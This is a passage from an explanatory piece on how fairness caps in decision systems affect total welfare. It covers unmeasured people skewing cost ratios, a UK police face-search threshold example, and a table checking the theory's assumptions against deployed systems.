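Leaving people out can also distort the estimated welfare loss from a cap that does bind. Suppose the survey covers the ten streets but misses an eleventh. The table compares the apparent and actual welfare loss from a cap of 9 on the surveyed streets when one of the plans also harms the missing street.

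| Burden on the missing street | Measured cost ratio | Actual cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60 units under plan A, none under plan B | 9 | 90/70 ≈ 1.3 |
| 100 units under plan A, none under plan B | 9 | 1, because plan B has the lowest total |
| None under plan A, 60 units under plan B | 9 | 150/10 = 15 |

In the last row, the company's plan to protect the worst-off street creates a new worst-off street with 60 units. The actual ratio is also above 11, which would be the limit if the cap covered all eleven streets. If $m$ people are not measured and each may bear up to $H$ units, the limit for $n$ measured people becomes $n + mH/D$, provided the true optimum breaks the cap for at least one measured person. The ratio is bounded only if $H$ is bounded.

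Police officers use the face-search software, but the people most at risk from a wrong match are those whose custody photographs are in the database. The database holds about 19 million of these photographs, and police run around 25,000 searches a month. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match directly affects the person whose photo comes up, rather than the unknown person in the search photo.

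The police chiefs' figures counted potential leads, so they showed the loss from the higher threshold but not the benefit to people who would otherwise have come under suspicion. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a wrong match. The government later asked inspectors to find out whether the bias had affected anyone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. Without the number of people questioned, it isn't possible to say whether raising the threshold reduced total welfare.

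### Which assumptions do deployed systems meet?

| Assumption | Bounds that need it | Do deployed systems meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A unit of disutility means the same for everyone | All bounds on total welfare | Rarely. Minutes of delay are easy to compare, but their effects on people differ. |
| The operator knows everyone's disutility | All, as statements about actual welfare | No. Systems estimate it, and people can misreport it. |
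| Disutility is never negative | The limits of $n$ and $1/p$ | Only if nobody gains, or if the operator measures from each person's best outcome. |
| Some option meets the cap | All bounds on a cap | Not always, if an authority picks the number in advance. |
| Everyone has the same cap | The limits of $n$ and $1/p$ | Yes for a single published limit, but not for promises based on each person's own situation. |
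| The capped groups include everyone | The limit of $1/p$ | Only if the records are complete. |
| Options can be mixed | The max-min theorem and the guarantee for partly loosened caps | Yes for divisible resources and many repeated decisions, but not for one-off choices between whole plans. |
| Everyone has the same maximum utility | The max-min theorem in its basic form | Rarely. Refugee groups, for example, have very different job prospects. |
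| Everyone makes the same trip and delays grow linearly | The routing limit of 4/3 | No, for traffic across a city. |
| Harms add up over time | Bounds on cumulative caps | Roughly for lost earnings or minor delays, but not for death or lasting injury. |
| Decisions don't change later options | Bounds calculated separately for each round | Not in lending, where each loan can change a borrower's score. |
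| The decision-maker has full control | All, as statements about what actually happens | Only partly. Police forces had a protective threshold reversed within about a month. |
| The operator counts everyone affected | All, as statements about total welfare | Often not, especially when the people harmed are not users. |
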